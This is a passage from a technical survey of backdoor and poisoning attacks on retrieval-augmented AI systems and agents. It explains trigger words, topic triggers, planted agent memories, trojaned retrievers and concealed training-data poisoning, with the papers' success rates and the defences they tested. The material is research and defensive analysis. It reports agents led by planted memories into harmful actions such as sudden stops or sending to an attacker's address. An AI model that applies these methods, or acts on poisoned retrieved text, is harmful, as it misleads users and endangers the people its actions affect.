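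The planted text does not carry over well to other retrievers either, though it did carry over to a different document collection in tests by Chaudhari and colleagues. A passage they optimized for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on the further-trained version, and never on two unrelated retrievers. A passage they made with MS MARCO reached the top five every time when they moved it to the Natural Questions collection and kept the same retriever.

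Contriever is also not representative of other retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif found it abnormally vulnerable, with a single planted passage reaching the top ten for every test question on a chosen subject. Even if the distance predicts viability well for Contriever, another retriever might have far fewer viable words or need a much larger distance.

One reason is that retrievers spread texts through the embedding space in different ways. If embeddings with 768 numbers pointed evenly in all directions, two random texts would typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. This is about right for the retriever MiniLM, where Ben-Tov and Sharif measured an average of 0.016 between search questions and unrelated offensive statements. For another retriever, E5, the average was 0.685 because E5 places all texts in a narrow part of the space. A similarity of 0.6 would therefore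 be high in MiniLM but below the average for unrelated texts in E5. Distances between group averages also differ in scale, so an operator can't apply one retriever's danger level to another.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with more uneven embedding spaces tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that this is because one passage can lie close to many queries at once. They leave testing whether the unevenness is the cause to future work. It is also unclear whether unevenness helps a trigger-word backdoor. Their attack only had to get passages retrieved for the chosen queries, with no penalty if the passages also appeared for others. A backdoor passage must also stay out of the top-k when the trigger is absent, so a passage that is close to every query would not work.

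### Common names and rare strings

The attacker has to choose between a word that people type often and one that stands out more. If N users ask a question each, a share f of the questions contain the trigger, and the attack succeeds on a share a of those, the backdoor affects

N × f × a

questions. A brand name that appears in one question out of a thousand, with a success rate of only 60%, affects 60 questions in 100,000. A nonsense string with a success rate of 100% affects none unless someone types it. The attacker would have to enter it personally or get it into text that other people paste into their questions. A natural trigger needs no such help, and the queries look normal, so an operator who reads the logs after a complaint will find a customer asking about an iPhone and no sign of an attack.

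A common trigger also has disadvantages for the attacker. The knowledge base is likely to contain many good passages about a famous product, which raises the cutoff. Ordinary testing is also more likely to expose the backdoor than if the trigger were a nonsense string, which would almost never come up. A test with 100 randomly chosen questions has about a 10% chance of including a trigger that appears in one question out of a thousand, and about a 63% chance if the trigger appears in one out of a hundred.

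The claim that rare strings separate better is plausible but not well tested. It fits the finding by Kurita and colleagues that models put more weight on informative words, and if a string appears in only one document, no other document can compete for a top-k place by matching it. But Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrievers favoured common names, so a retriever might not have learned to represent a very rare one distinctly. The test on 198 words can't settle this because it included only words that appeared in at least 50 of roughly a million queries, which left out truly rare ones.

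### Listing the words most at risk

Operators can use the same distance to decide which words to watch, and they have an advantage over the attacker because they have real user questions. They can compute the distance for each name and product in their logs, then sort the words by distance. Checking 198 words with 50 queries each, plus one shared set of 50 comparison queries, requires embedding 9,950 queries. If a new product has no queries yet, operators can add its name to existing questions, much as the attacker does.

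A word near the top of the list is worth checking more closely, and the operator can do this without writing any adversarial text. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimated how well an attack could do by averaging the embeddings of the targeted queries, treating the average as an ideal passage embedding, and counting how often it reached the top ten. The text from their real attack achieved most of the ideal embedding's success on all nine retrievers, so the estimate gives a fair idea of what a capable attacker could achieve.

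For a trigger word, the operator would have to adapt this test by building an ideal embedding that points towards queries with the word and away from those without it, then counting how often it reaches the top-k in each group. The counts estimate the retrieval failure rate and the false activation rate under the system's real cutoffs, which the attacker can't see. The operator should count on fresh queries, since almost any word looks separable on the queries used to build the embedding. With a dot-product retriever, the ideal embedding's norm should also be no larger than those of ordinary passages, or nearly every word will seem dangerous. None of the researchers above has tried this version, so it would need checking against real attacks before anyone relied on it.

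The list ranks words only by how easy they are to exploit. An attacker also needs a motive, so a company's own brand name may deserve more attention than a word that is slightly easier to exploit but that nobody would gain from attacking. Words in the middle of the ranking can't be assumed safe, because the distance predicts poorly there, and the list leaves out triggers made of several words. The operator also has to recompute the list whenever the retriever changes.

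## Topics and invented phrases as triggers

An attacker who wants to influence what a system tells people about the Republican Party can't rely on the word "Republican" alone, because some users will ask about Donald Trump, red states or the pro-life movement without naming the party. *BadRAG* (Xue and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a topic as the trigger, so that any of a set of related words activates the backdoor. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an invented phrase that hardly anyone would type by chance, and plants false memories that the system retrieves when a query contains the phrase.

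### Fitting a passage to a topic

Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the retriever but knows nothing about the generator. The attacker collects words that often appear in news or Wikipedia articles on the topic and adds them to ordinary questions. The questions with an added word are positive examples, which should retrieve the planted passage. The questions without one are negative examples, which should not. For one positive example, the attacker looks for the passage p with the lowest value of

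C(p) = −log [ exp(s_t) / (exp(s_t) + Σ exp(s_i)) ]

Here s_t is the passage's score for the question with the trigger, and s_i is its score for the i-th question without the trigger. C is close to zero when s_t is far above every s_i.

Chaudhari and colleagues used an average difference, L, for the same purpose, but the two formulas can rate passages differently. Suppose a passage scores 5 on every triggered question and 1 on each of three ordinary questions. Then L is −4 and C is about 0.05. If the ordinary scores are −1, −1 and 5 instead, their average is still 1, so L stays at −4, but C rises to about 0.70. The exponential in C gives the highest ordinary score the most weight, so C is higher for a passage that even one ordinary question might retrieve.

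### Why a topic needs several passages

A passage aimed at one word has to match the shift that the word produces in a query's embedding. "Trump" and "pro-life" produce different shifts, and one passage can't point in two directions at once. Suppose a topic has m words whose shifts are equally long, and the cosine similarity between any two of the shifts is c. The best single passage then has a cosine similarity of

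√((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

with each shift. For one word this is 1. For ten words with unrelated shifts (c = 0) it is only 0.32, but for ten words with fairly similar shifts (c = 0.5) it is 0.74. One passage can therefore serve a group of similar words much better than a mixed group.

When Xue and colleagues fitted each passage to all the words of a topic together, ten passages reached 29.6% of the triggered questions, and 200 passages reached only 71.5%. Making a separate passage for each word works better but requires many passages. To reduce the number, they grouped the single-word passages whose embeddings were close together, then fitted one new passage to each group of words. Ten of these merged passages reached 98.2% of the triggered questions. For the topic of Donald Trump, they used 40 keywords, or about four per passage.

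*UniC-RAG* (2025) applies the same idea to large sets of questions with no shared topic. It groups similar questions before fitting a text to each group, because a text fitted to a random group would match few of that group's questions well. Ben-Tov and Sharif showed that finding the best way to divide queries among several passages is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. They used k-means instead, the standard grouping method that Xue and colleagues also used.

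### How often the planted passages were retrieved

Xue and colleagues tested a topic they call "Republic" on the question collections Natural Questions, MS MARCO and SQuAD. SQuAD has only about 23,000 passages. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten with the trigger and, in brackets, without it. ANCE is a retriever trained on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
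|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% (0.43%) | 99.1% (0.12%) | 100% (0.54%) |
| The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues | 16.9% (0.11%) | 35.7% (0.29%) | 42.9% (0.11%) |
| ANCE | 74.9% (0.18%) | 29.6% (0.09%) | 81.5% (0.35%) |

Contriever is again the easiest target by far. The other two retrievers each resisted the attack best on the collection they were trained on, which was Natural Questions for Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and MS MARCO for ANCE. Training on a collection probably leads a retriever to give that collection's relevant passages higher scores, which raises the cutoff a planted passage has to beat. Both were most vulnerable on SQuAD, where a planted passage has the least competition.

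The rates without the trigger are low, but they were measured on general questions, few of which are about politics. A question about the Democratic Party would be a harder test, since its embedding is probably much closer to those of the targeted questions. Xue and colleagues give "Analyze Biden's immigration policy" as an example of a question that should not activate a backdoor about Trump, but they report no rate for such closely related questions.

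They also made the triggered questions for these tests by inserting topic words at random positions. Ben-Tov and Sharif used real questions instead. They chose eight concepts that recur in MS MARCO, including Harry Potter, fitted passages to half of the questions about each concept and tested them on the other half. With six of the nine retrievers, at least one of ten fitted passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the new questions, on average. With all nine, at least one reached the top hundred almost every time. In the 2025 version of their study, they added newer retrievers built on language models. Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and Stella was slightly less so.

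These passages aren't a backdoor, though, because the formula used to create them includes no negative examples. Retrieval for unrelated questions may still be rare. When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed a hundred passages at questions on every subject, most retrievers placed one in the top ten for only 5% to 20% of new questions. A passage fitted to Harry Potter should appear for unrelated questions far less often than that.

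### From retrieval to a changed answer

Xue and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus refuse to answer. Telling GPT-4 to ignore the retrieved passages made it refuse in only 2.38% of cases. Text that exploited the models' safety training worked much better. With ten planted passages, GPT-4 refused 71.7% to 74.6% of the triggered questions, depending on the collection, Llama-2-7B refused 82.9% to 86.7%, and Claude 3 Opus refused at least 98.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's high rate to its stronger safety training, which would mean that making a model more cautious also made this attack easier.

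None of the three models refused more than 0.3% of the questions without the trigger. This is an imperfect baseline, because inserting "Red States" into a question about a film might confuse a model even without an attack. The accuracy figures suggest that this had little effect. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 refused 74.6% of the triggered questions and answered 19.1% correctly, so it got about 6% wrong, compared with about 7% without the trigger.

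Xue and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the planted passages, which gives their results on opinions a proper baseline. For each topic, they had ChatGPT write 300 open-ended questions and rate whether the answers were negative. The planted text came from real but one-sided articles.

| Topic | Negative answers from GPT-4 without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.22% | 72.0% |
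| TikTok | 3.01% | 79.2% |
| Chinese | 0.00% | 29.7% |

This is closer to real reputational damage than the fixed statements of hatred that Chaudhari and colleagues produced. ChatGPT rated the quality of GPT-4's answers about Trump at 7.31 out of 10 under attack and 7.56 without it, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a fault. But any rating below zero on a scale from −5 to +5 counted as negative, so the table does not distinguish mild criticism from harsh criticism.

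The figure for "Chinese" seems to be low because GPT-4 resisted using the negative articles, not because the system failed to retrieve them. When Xue and colleagues planted favourable articles instead, GPT-4's positive answers on the same topic rose from 51.6% to 95.2%, so planted passages must have reached the model most of the time, even on such a broad topic. Xue and colleagues suspect that models have had more safety training on race than on a recent company like TikTok.

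The paper states that the ten passages make up 0.04% of the knowledge base. This is right for the collections of 23,000 to 30,000 passages, but the attack needed a much smaller share of the large collections. In Natural Questions, which has 2.6 million passages, ten passages are only 0.0004%.

Later work also tries to shift opinions. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) uses a publicly available ranking model to compute added text that fits all the queries on a topic at once. *FlippedRAG* (2025) also uses the term "topic", but for a single controversial question that the attacker knows in advance. It is therefore query-specific poisoning by the definitions used here, although it shows that an attacker can try to shift opinions without access to the retriever's weights.

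### An invented phrase and a planted memory

Chen and colleagues attacked agents, which are language models that take actions, such as running code or controlling a vehicle. Many agents keep a memory of earlier requests and what they did in response. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar entries and uses them as examples. The attacker plants entries in this memory. Each one pairs an ordinary request that contains the trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as stopping suddenly on the road.

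In *BadRAG* the attacker adjusts the passage to suit words that users already type. Here the attacker adjusts the phrase that goes into the request. A program searches for a phrase that minimizes

−(average distance from the triggered requests to the ordinary memories) + λ × (average distance from the triggered requests to their own centre)

where λ sets the balance between the two terms, and cluster centres stand in for the ordinary memories. The first term pushes requests with the phrase into an empty part of the embedding space, and the second packs them together there. Further conditions keep the phrase readable and make the harmful action likely.

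Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and the third is zero for ordinary requests and memories. Adding the phrase moves a request to (0.2, 0.1, 0.97). A planted entry with the same phrase but a different request might lie at (0.1, 0.2, 0.97). Its cosine similarity to the triggered request is 0.99, while that of an ordinary memory at (1, 0, 0) is only 0.20. Because no ordinary memories lie near the triggered request, an entry needs only a very low similarity to be retrieved, so a few planted entries can work for requests on any subject. A request without the phrase stays among the ordinary memories and doesn't retrieve the planted ones.

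The empty region matters for retrieval. When the first term was removed from the search, with GPT-3.5 as the generator, the retrieval rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for a driving agent, from 65.5% to 25.5% for a question-answering agent, and from 98.9% to 65.6% for an agent that handles health records.

Unlike the passages of Chaudhari and colleagues, the phrase also transferred well to other retrievers, including one from OpenAI whose weights are not public. Chen and colleagues think this is because a phrase with an unusual meaning is unusual for any retriever trained on similar data.

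### What the three agents did

The next table averages the results over two kinds of retriever. Retrieval counts as successful only if all the examples the agent retrieved were planted. The last two columns show how often the agent then chose the harmful action.

| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted | Successful retrieval | Harmful action, GPT-3.5 | Harmful action, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
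| Driving | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 81% | 67% | 94% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 64% | 64% | 22% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 (0.3%) | 98% | 95% | 15% |

The driving agent used a small version of Llama 3 trained further for driving, which may be why it copied the planted examples so readily. The general version mostly didn't follow them, even when it was given nothing else.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim an average attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. Only the retrieval rate, which averages 81.2%, supports the first figure. The second is too low for the health-records agent, where two poisoned entries in 700 are about 0.3%. That agent started with four memories, and the researchers added 700 because nearly every attack they tried succeeded with so few memories. A new assistant with an almost empty memory is therefore probably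 the easiest target.

They also report an end-to-end rate of 62.6%, the share of tests with real harm, such as a collision, but it is unclear which tests this rate covers. For the health-records agent with Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, the end-to-end rate was 68.9%, even though the agent chose the harmful action in only 7.7% of the cases with successful retrieval. If the rate covers all tests, most of that harm must have had some other cause, and the paper gives no rate without an attack for comparison. If it covers only the tests in which the agent chose the harmful action, multiplying the three rates gives an average of about 29% across all tests.

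The agents worked almost normally without the phrase. Across the twelve combinations of agent, generator and retriever, changes in accuracy ranged from −4.0 to +3.3 percentage points, and the largest drop was in question answering.

### How a false memory gets in and survives

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the memory directly. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, the attacker can only tamper with something that a tool returns to the agent during a task. The benchmark describes the memory with two formulas:

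M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

After each session, the agent updates its memory using the record of that session. Before each session, it retrieves memories for the new request. If the agent reads a poisoned web page in session 5, it can store the attacker's text at the end of that session and retrieve it from session 6 onwards. Taking down the page after session 5 would not help, because the agent would already have its own copy.

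However, many agents summarize text and keep only what seems useful, and *MemPoison* (2026) points out that this can destroy the exact wording on which a trigger depends. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of changing the trigger phrase in the request while leaving the planted entries alone. Inserting three random letters cut the driving agent's retrieval rate from 80.0% to 46.9%, and rephrasing cut it to 66.0%, although the question-answering agent showed no such fall. *MemPoison* notes that names tend to survive summarizing word for word, so a name-like trigger is more durable.

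*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack triggered by everyday requests, such as "send an email" or "schedule a meeting", rather than a special phrase. The planted memory resembles one of these requests and has no effect until the user makes one. The agent may then add the attacker's address to the message.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on several routes into an agent's memory. Storing and retrieving more makes an assistant seem attentive, but it also made the agents easier to exploit. The researchers found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. One likely reason is that a filter that checks web pages for instructions has no page to check when the text comes back weeks later as the agent's own memory.

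### Who supplies the trigger and who is harmed

When the trigger is a topic, ordinary users supply it, and the harm falls on them and on the person or company they ask about. A topic also reaches more people than a single word does. If each of 40 keywords appears in one of every 10,000 questions, and no question contains two of them, then 400 of every 100,000 questions contain a trigger. But at the 0.43% rate for Contriever on Natural Questions, about 430 other questions would retrieve a planted passage by accident, though not all of these would get a different answer as a result.

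A long invented phrase should almost never activate the backdoor by accident. But the health-records agent's trigger had only two tokens, which may be no longer than one ordinary word. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on clean requests but not how often those requests retrieved a planted entry, so they could have missed rare accidental activations.

An attacker who types the phrase into their own request can harm other people only if the agent's actions can affect them, for example by deleting patients' records. If attackers can add text to someone else's request, they could try a direct instruction instead, but a filter is less likely to catch a harmless-looking phrase.

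When the trigger is an everyday request, the user supplies it unknowingly, perhaps several times a day, and the agent acts with that user's own email account and files. But the backdoor is also easier to discover, because one that responds to "send an email" will show up the first time anyone checks the list of recipients.

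## Backdoors trained into the search model

If the retriever hasn't been modified, a planted document can only exploit how it already responds to a word. An attacker who can change the retriever's weights can train it to respond to almost any trigger. The planted text then doesn't need the computed wording that Chaudhari and colleagues used, and some attacks need no planted text.

### How training decides what matches

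Contrastive training starts from pairs, each consisting of a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, the training program calculates

loss = −log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(s_i/τ)) ]

Here s is the question's score with its own passage, and each s_i is its score with some other passage, called a negative. The constant τ sets how much small differences in score matter. The program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which pulls the embeddings of the question and its passage together and pushes the negatives away. Suppose τ is 1 and a question scores 2 with its own passage and 1.5 with a single negative. The fraction in the brackets is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

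Any feature that a question shares with its own passage, but not with the negatives, can lower the loss. Suppose an attacker puts a grammatical error into the question and another into its passage. If one number in each embedding comes to represent errors, the product of those two numbers adds some amount w to the score only when both texts contain an error. With w = 1, the question scores 3 with its own passage, and the loss falls to 0.20. Training therefore tends to increase w.

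Suppose w is 3 at the end of training, and the attacker plants an irrelevant advertisement that contains an error. If a question contains an error, the advertisement scores 0 + 3 = 3 and beats the correct passage, which has no errors and scores 2. If the question has no error, the advertisement scores 0.

### Grammatical errors as a trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind in *Whispers in Grammars* (2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*. They inserted typical errors from a collection of student essays, such as wrong verb forms and missing articles, into 20% of the training pairs.

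Each altered question kept its original passage. In one example, a question about the cast of the film *Logan's Run* has a wrong verb form, and its passage has a wrong article but still describes the film. A reviewer who checks whether the passage answers the question will find that it does. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. The training data contain no harmful text, because the attacker adds it to the knowledge base later.

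Long and colleagues used the retriever design of Karpukhin and colleagues and the same 21 million Wikipedia passages. They put errors into 10,000 randomly chosen passages (0.048% of the total) to stand in for the attacker's text. The table shows how often at least one altered passage reached the top five results, and how often the correct passage did.

| Question collection | Planted passage, question without errors | Planted passage, question with errors | Correct passage, clean retriever, no errors | Correct passage, backdoored retriever, no errors |
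|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 33.5% | 34.1% |

An operator who tested the two retrievers on well-written questions would see almost no difference. But the attack is much less reliable than the planted document for "iPhone", with success rates below 20% on three of the five collections.

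These results lack a baseline for the clean retriever on questions with errors, but a separate test with Contriever includes one. The clean version retrieved a planted passage for 1.6% of such questions and the backdoored version for 8.9%, so most of the effect in that test came from the backdoor.

The attack was much more effective when the retriever was trained with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it. Developers often use them because they make a retriever more accurate. On WebQuestions, the attack succeeded for 3.5% of questions when all the negatives came from other training pairs, and for 59.9% when all of them were hard negatives.

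The formula explains the difference. Negatives taken from other training pairs include poisoned passages, which also contain errors. If the negative in the example had an error, its score would also rise by w, the fraction would stay at 0.62, and training would gain nothing by increasing w. This happens less often with hard negatives, which come mostly from clean text. Long and colleagues checked this explanation using a mixture of both kinds of negatives, and removing the poisoned passages from the negatives raised the success rate from 10.3% to 50.1%. However, training on hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because 14.5% of questions without errors retrieved a planted passage.

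### Is a grammatical error too common to be a good trigger?

To show that their trigger is realistic, Long and colleagues cite an estimate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails. If questions had the same rate and each word were equally likely to be wrong, about 69% of eight-word questions would contain a mistake. This would expose many users to the attack, but it would also make the backdoor hard to hide, because an operator who tested the system on real customer questions instead of a clean benchmark would soon see planted passages.

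The researchers also tried three defences. The first two checked whether passages were improbable according to a language model or had embeddings of unusual length, but the planted passages looked much like ordinary ones on both measures. The third, paraphrasing the questions with ChatGPT before the search, worked far better. In a smaller test with 210,000 passages, it cut the attack's success rate from 6.6% to 0.1%, about the same as for questions without errors.

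Long and colleagues consider paraphrasing impractical because operators would have to anticipate the attack and because a paraphrase can change a question's meaning. The first objection is weak for systems that already rewrite every question. But paraphrasing worked against this attack because it corrected the grammar. It would usually leave a brand name in place, so it's a poor defence against a trigger like "iPhone".

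### TrojanRAG and its separate links

Altering a fifth of someone else's training data would be difficult for an outsider. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes how Carlini and Terzis attacked another kind of model by altering less than 0.1% of its training data, though it isn't clear that text retrievers are as easy to poison.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker trains the retriever, plants passages in the knowledge base and publishes the result for others to use. Nobody else reviews the training pairs, so the attacker doesn't need clean labels. The researchers paired questions containing a trigger with passages, written by GPT-4, that supported a false answer. For Natural Questions, they poisoned 1,200 questions, about 2% of the total, and planted five passages for each.

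Cheng and colleagues trained several backdoors into one retriever, each with its own trigger and false answer. "Who" questions led to "Jordan", "where" questions to "China" and "when" questions to "2024". If two triggers moved queries in similar directions, a "where" question could retrieve passages about Jordan, and the generator might decline to answer. The researchers therefore wanted the directions to be at right angles. The dot product of two such directions is zero, so one trigger doesn't raise the score of passages that match the other.

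Their evidence for this separation is mixed. In two-dimensional plots, the groups of triggered questions are clearly separated. But their mathematical proof assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and this isn't true of neural networks in general. They also found the triggers still worked well when swapped between links, so the system may be selecting the false answer largely from the question's own wording, such as "who" or "where".

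The trigger can be a rare string or a common phrase. Rare strings such as "cf" suit attackers who type the question themselves, for example to produce a false answer and spread it as a rumour. Cheng and colleagues chose such strings partly because they hoped the backdoor would survive later training. Users type common phrases such as "Can you tell me" without knowing that these words activate the backdoor. The table shows how often answers to Natural Questions queries containing a trigger included the attacker's exact answer.

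| Generator | Clean system | Rare string | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| ChatGLM | 57.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma | 2.5% | 76.5% | 86.0% |

All these figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test questions, so the difference between 90.0% and 89.0% means little. The common phrase was about as effective as the rare string on this collection. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one passage, Vicuna gave the attacker's answer for 75.0% of questions with a rare string and 60.9% with a common phrase.

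ChatGLM's baseline is strange because the clean system already gave the attacker's answer more than half the time. After the same baseline correction as in the "iPhone" results, the attack changed at least 62% of the answers that would otherwise have differed from the attacker's. For Vicuna, the corrected figure with the rare string is 89%.

The clean system also differs from the backdoored one in two ways, because it has an ordinary retriever and no planted passages. GPT-4 wrote the passages to fit particular questions, so an ordinary retriever might have found some of them too. Measuring what the retriever's backdoor adds would require testing the planted passages with an ordinary retriever.

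The backdoor had little effect on questions without a trigger, so it would be hard to notice from those questions alone. On Natural Questions, Vicuna's responses contained the correct answer 42.0% of the time with the clean system, and 39.3% or 43.8% with the backdoored one, depending on the type of trigger.

### Who would install a doctored retriever?

Operators usually download a retriever from a public site such as Hugging Face. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that poisoning a retriever's training data is often impractical, because developers seldom release the data and outsiders rarely control the training. They propose that an attacker could instead download a popular retriever, edit its weights and upload the altered copy.

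Researchers tested this edit on two recent models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, without using the original training data. For 100 chosen questions from Natural Questions, it raised the average number of malicious passages in the top five from 2.65 to 4.93. Malicious passages therefore already filled about half of the top five before the edit. The edit also targets chosen questions rather than a trigger word, so it is closer to query-specific poisoning than to a backdoor. Still, it shows that an attacker can tamper with a current embedding model with few resources.

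Getting people to use the backdoored copy is harder than making it. An operator who downloads BGE-M3 from its original publisher won't receive a stranger's version. The risk is higher for a model advertised as an improvement, such as a retriever adapted to medical records or computer code, because there is no trusted original to choose instead. Benchmark scores offer little protection. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited a retriever, and its results on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, stayed within 1% of the original's.

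The supply-chain route is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from how developers work and from experiments on researchers' own machines. These experiments show what a backdoored retriever could do once installed, but they don't measure how often anyone would install one.

### Ordinary words as triggers in 2025 and 2026

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a retriever that finds example code for programmers. The triggers were common words from descriptions of code, such as "file" and "get". When a request included one of them, the retriever favoured insecure code that contained a particular variable name.

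The planted code made up 0.05% of the knowledge base, or about eleven snippets out of 22,000, and reached the top five search results for 51.29% of the targeted requests, compared with about 1% for an earlier attack. GPT-4o then produced insecure code in more than 40% of the targeted cases. The choice of trigger words makes the result more worrying, because a programmer who asks for help with a file may well expect code that opens one and is unlikely to notice that it does so unsafely.

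Li and colleagues still had to plant code, but in *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) left the knowledge base unchanged, so operators who search only official manuals or other curated documents could also be exposed. They attacked an agent that searches repeatedly before it answers. The software attached the user's original question to every search, so a trigger in the question remained even when the agent changed its queries.

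In one attack, researchers trained the retriever to prefer irrelevant passages whenever the question contained the word "author". They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With the retriever E5, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 54.0 without the trigger to 25.6 with it. They also tested 90 questions in which "author" occurs naturally. On these questions, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever than with the original, depending on the retriever and the collection.

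In another attack, the word "author" made the retriever return an existing Wikipedia passage about Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, this passage ranked in the top three in every round of searching. In one case, the agent answered a question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the cathedral passage. An attacker can spoil an answer with any irrelevant passage, but still needs a passage containing a particular claim to promote that claim.

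Another version made the agent search for longer. At the highest setting, the average number of searches rose by 78% to 88% and the time to finish rose by 80% to 126%, while the answers got worse. An attacker could use a backdoored retriever to run up an operator's costs.

The cathedral backdoor was easier to detect than you would expect from its success rate. With E5 on TriviaQA, the backdoored retriever also returned the passage for 2.2% of questions without the trigger word, "author". Only about 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain that word, so out of 100,000 TriviaQA questions, about 800 would activate the backdoor as intended and about 2,200 would retrieve the passage by accident. The original retriever never returned the passage in the same tests, so an operator who counted how often each passage was retrieved would have a good chance of noticing.

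### More training does not remove it, but a clean replacement can

An operator who suspects that a downloaded retriever has a backdoor might try to repair it by training it further on clean pairs. Xu and colleagues tried this with 27,500 pairs, for 5 to 30 passes through the data. Even in the best result, F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before the repair. Setting the smallest 30% of the weights in certain layers to zero and then training further also gave an F1 of 25.5.

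The example with w shows why this can happen. For a question without the trigger, the extra term is zero whatever the size of w, so reducing w does not lower the loss. Only clean pairs that contain the trigger can reduce w. "Author" is an ordinary word, so the 27,500 pairs probably included some of these, but evidently not enough. If the operator knew the trigger, adding many clean pairs that contain it would probably work better.

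Xu and colleagues also adapted a method in which the defender adds a second, known backdoor and then removes it through further training, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. This removed the known backdoor but not the attacker's. The original method was designed for image classifiers, so a version designed for retrievers might work better. An attacker can also use this kind of procedure to make a backdoor harder to detect.

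Chaudhari and colleagues fitted a planted passage to an untouched retriever, Contriever, and it mostly stopped working on the further-trained version because it depended on the exact weights. A backdoor trained into the retriever can persist when the weights change, so a company that adapts a doctored retriever to its own documents may keep the backdoor and pass it on to anyone who uses the adapted version.

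Replacing the retriever is more reliable, as long as the new one isn't derived from the doctored copy. In the tests with original retrievers, the cathedral passage disappeared entirely from the top three, and the clean version of Contriever seldom retrieved the passages with grammatical errors. Training a new model from scratch also works, but only on clean data, since Long and colleagues' poisoned pairs would reintroduce the backdoor.

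After replacing the retriever, the operator has to re-embed the whole knowledge base, because similarity scores are meaningless when the query and the passages are embedded by different models. The operator should delete any planted passages at the same time. A clean retriever could still return TrojanRAG's false passages, for instance, because they discuss the questions they were written for.

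## Backdoors trained into the language model

A system with a clean retriever and knowledge base can still have a backdoor if an attacker has tampered with the generator's training data. Such attacks predate those on retrieval. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, which came four years before Phantom, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made "Apple iPhone" a trigger for negative text in a language model that did not use retrieval.

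They also hid the cause by leaving the phrase "Apple iPhone" out of the examples they added to the training data, so a search for the phrase would not have found those examples.

### How a sentence can teach a phrase it doesn't contain

The simplest way to create this backdoor is to add complaints about the iPhone to the training data, so that the model learns to follow the name with a complaint. The concealed version works because a model uses the same weights for many sentences, so training on one sentence changes what the model does with others.

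Let L_adv be a number that is low when the model does what the attacker wants on sentences containing the phrase. After one small training step on a planted example,

reduction in L_adv ≈ η × (g_adv · g_plant)

Here g_adv is the gradient of L_adv, which lists how fast L_adv changes as each weight changes. Similarly, g_plant is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the planted example, and η is the step size. The planted example helps the attacker whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive, whatever words the example contains.

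Suppose a model has only three weights and g_adv is (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). If an example that contains the phrase has the same gradient, the dot product is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A sentence without the phrase might have the gradient (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), which gives 0.08 + 0.06 + 0.00 = 0.14. That sentence helps the attacker a little more than half as much, and it also changes the third weight, which is unrelated to the attacker's goal.

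To find such sentences, Wallace and colleagues started with sentences that contained the trigger phrase. A program then replaced one token at a time, looking for replacements that would keep L_adv low after a training step, until the phrase was gone. In one of the iPhone examples, the program changed the company and product but kept the complaint about phones. The researchers assumed that an attacker wouldn't know the victim model's weights, so they made the sentences using several models of their own and tested them on newly trained models.

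Wallace and colleagues plotted the model's embeddings for the "James Bond" trigger described below. They found that, before the poisoning, many planted sentences were farther from the triggered sentences than ordinary training examples were. The attack therefore can't work only because the model represents planted and triggered sentences similarly. The plot included only ten planted sentences and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, so it reveals little about what else makes the attack work.

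### "James Bond" and "Apple iPhone"

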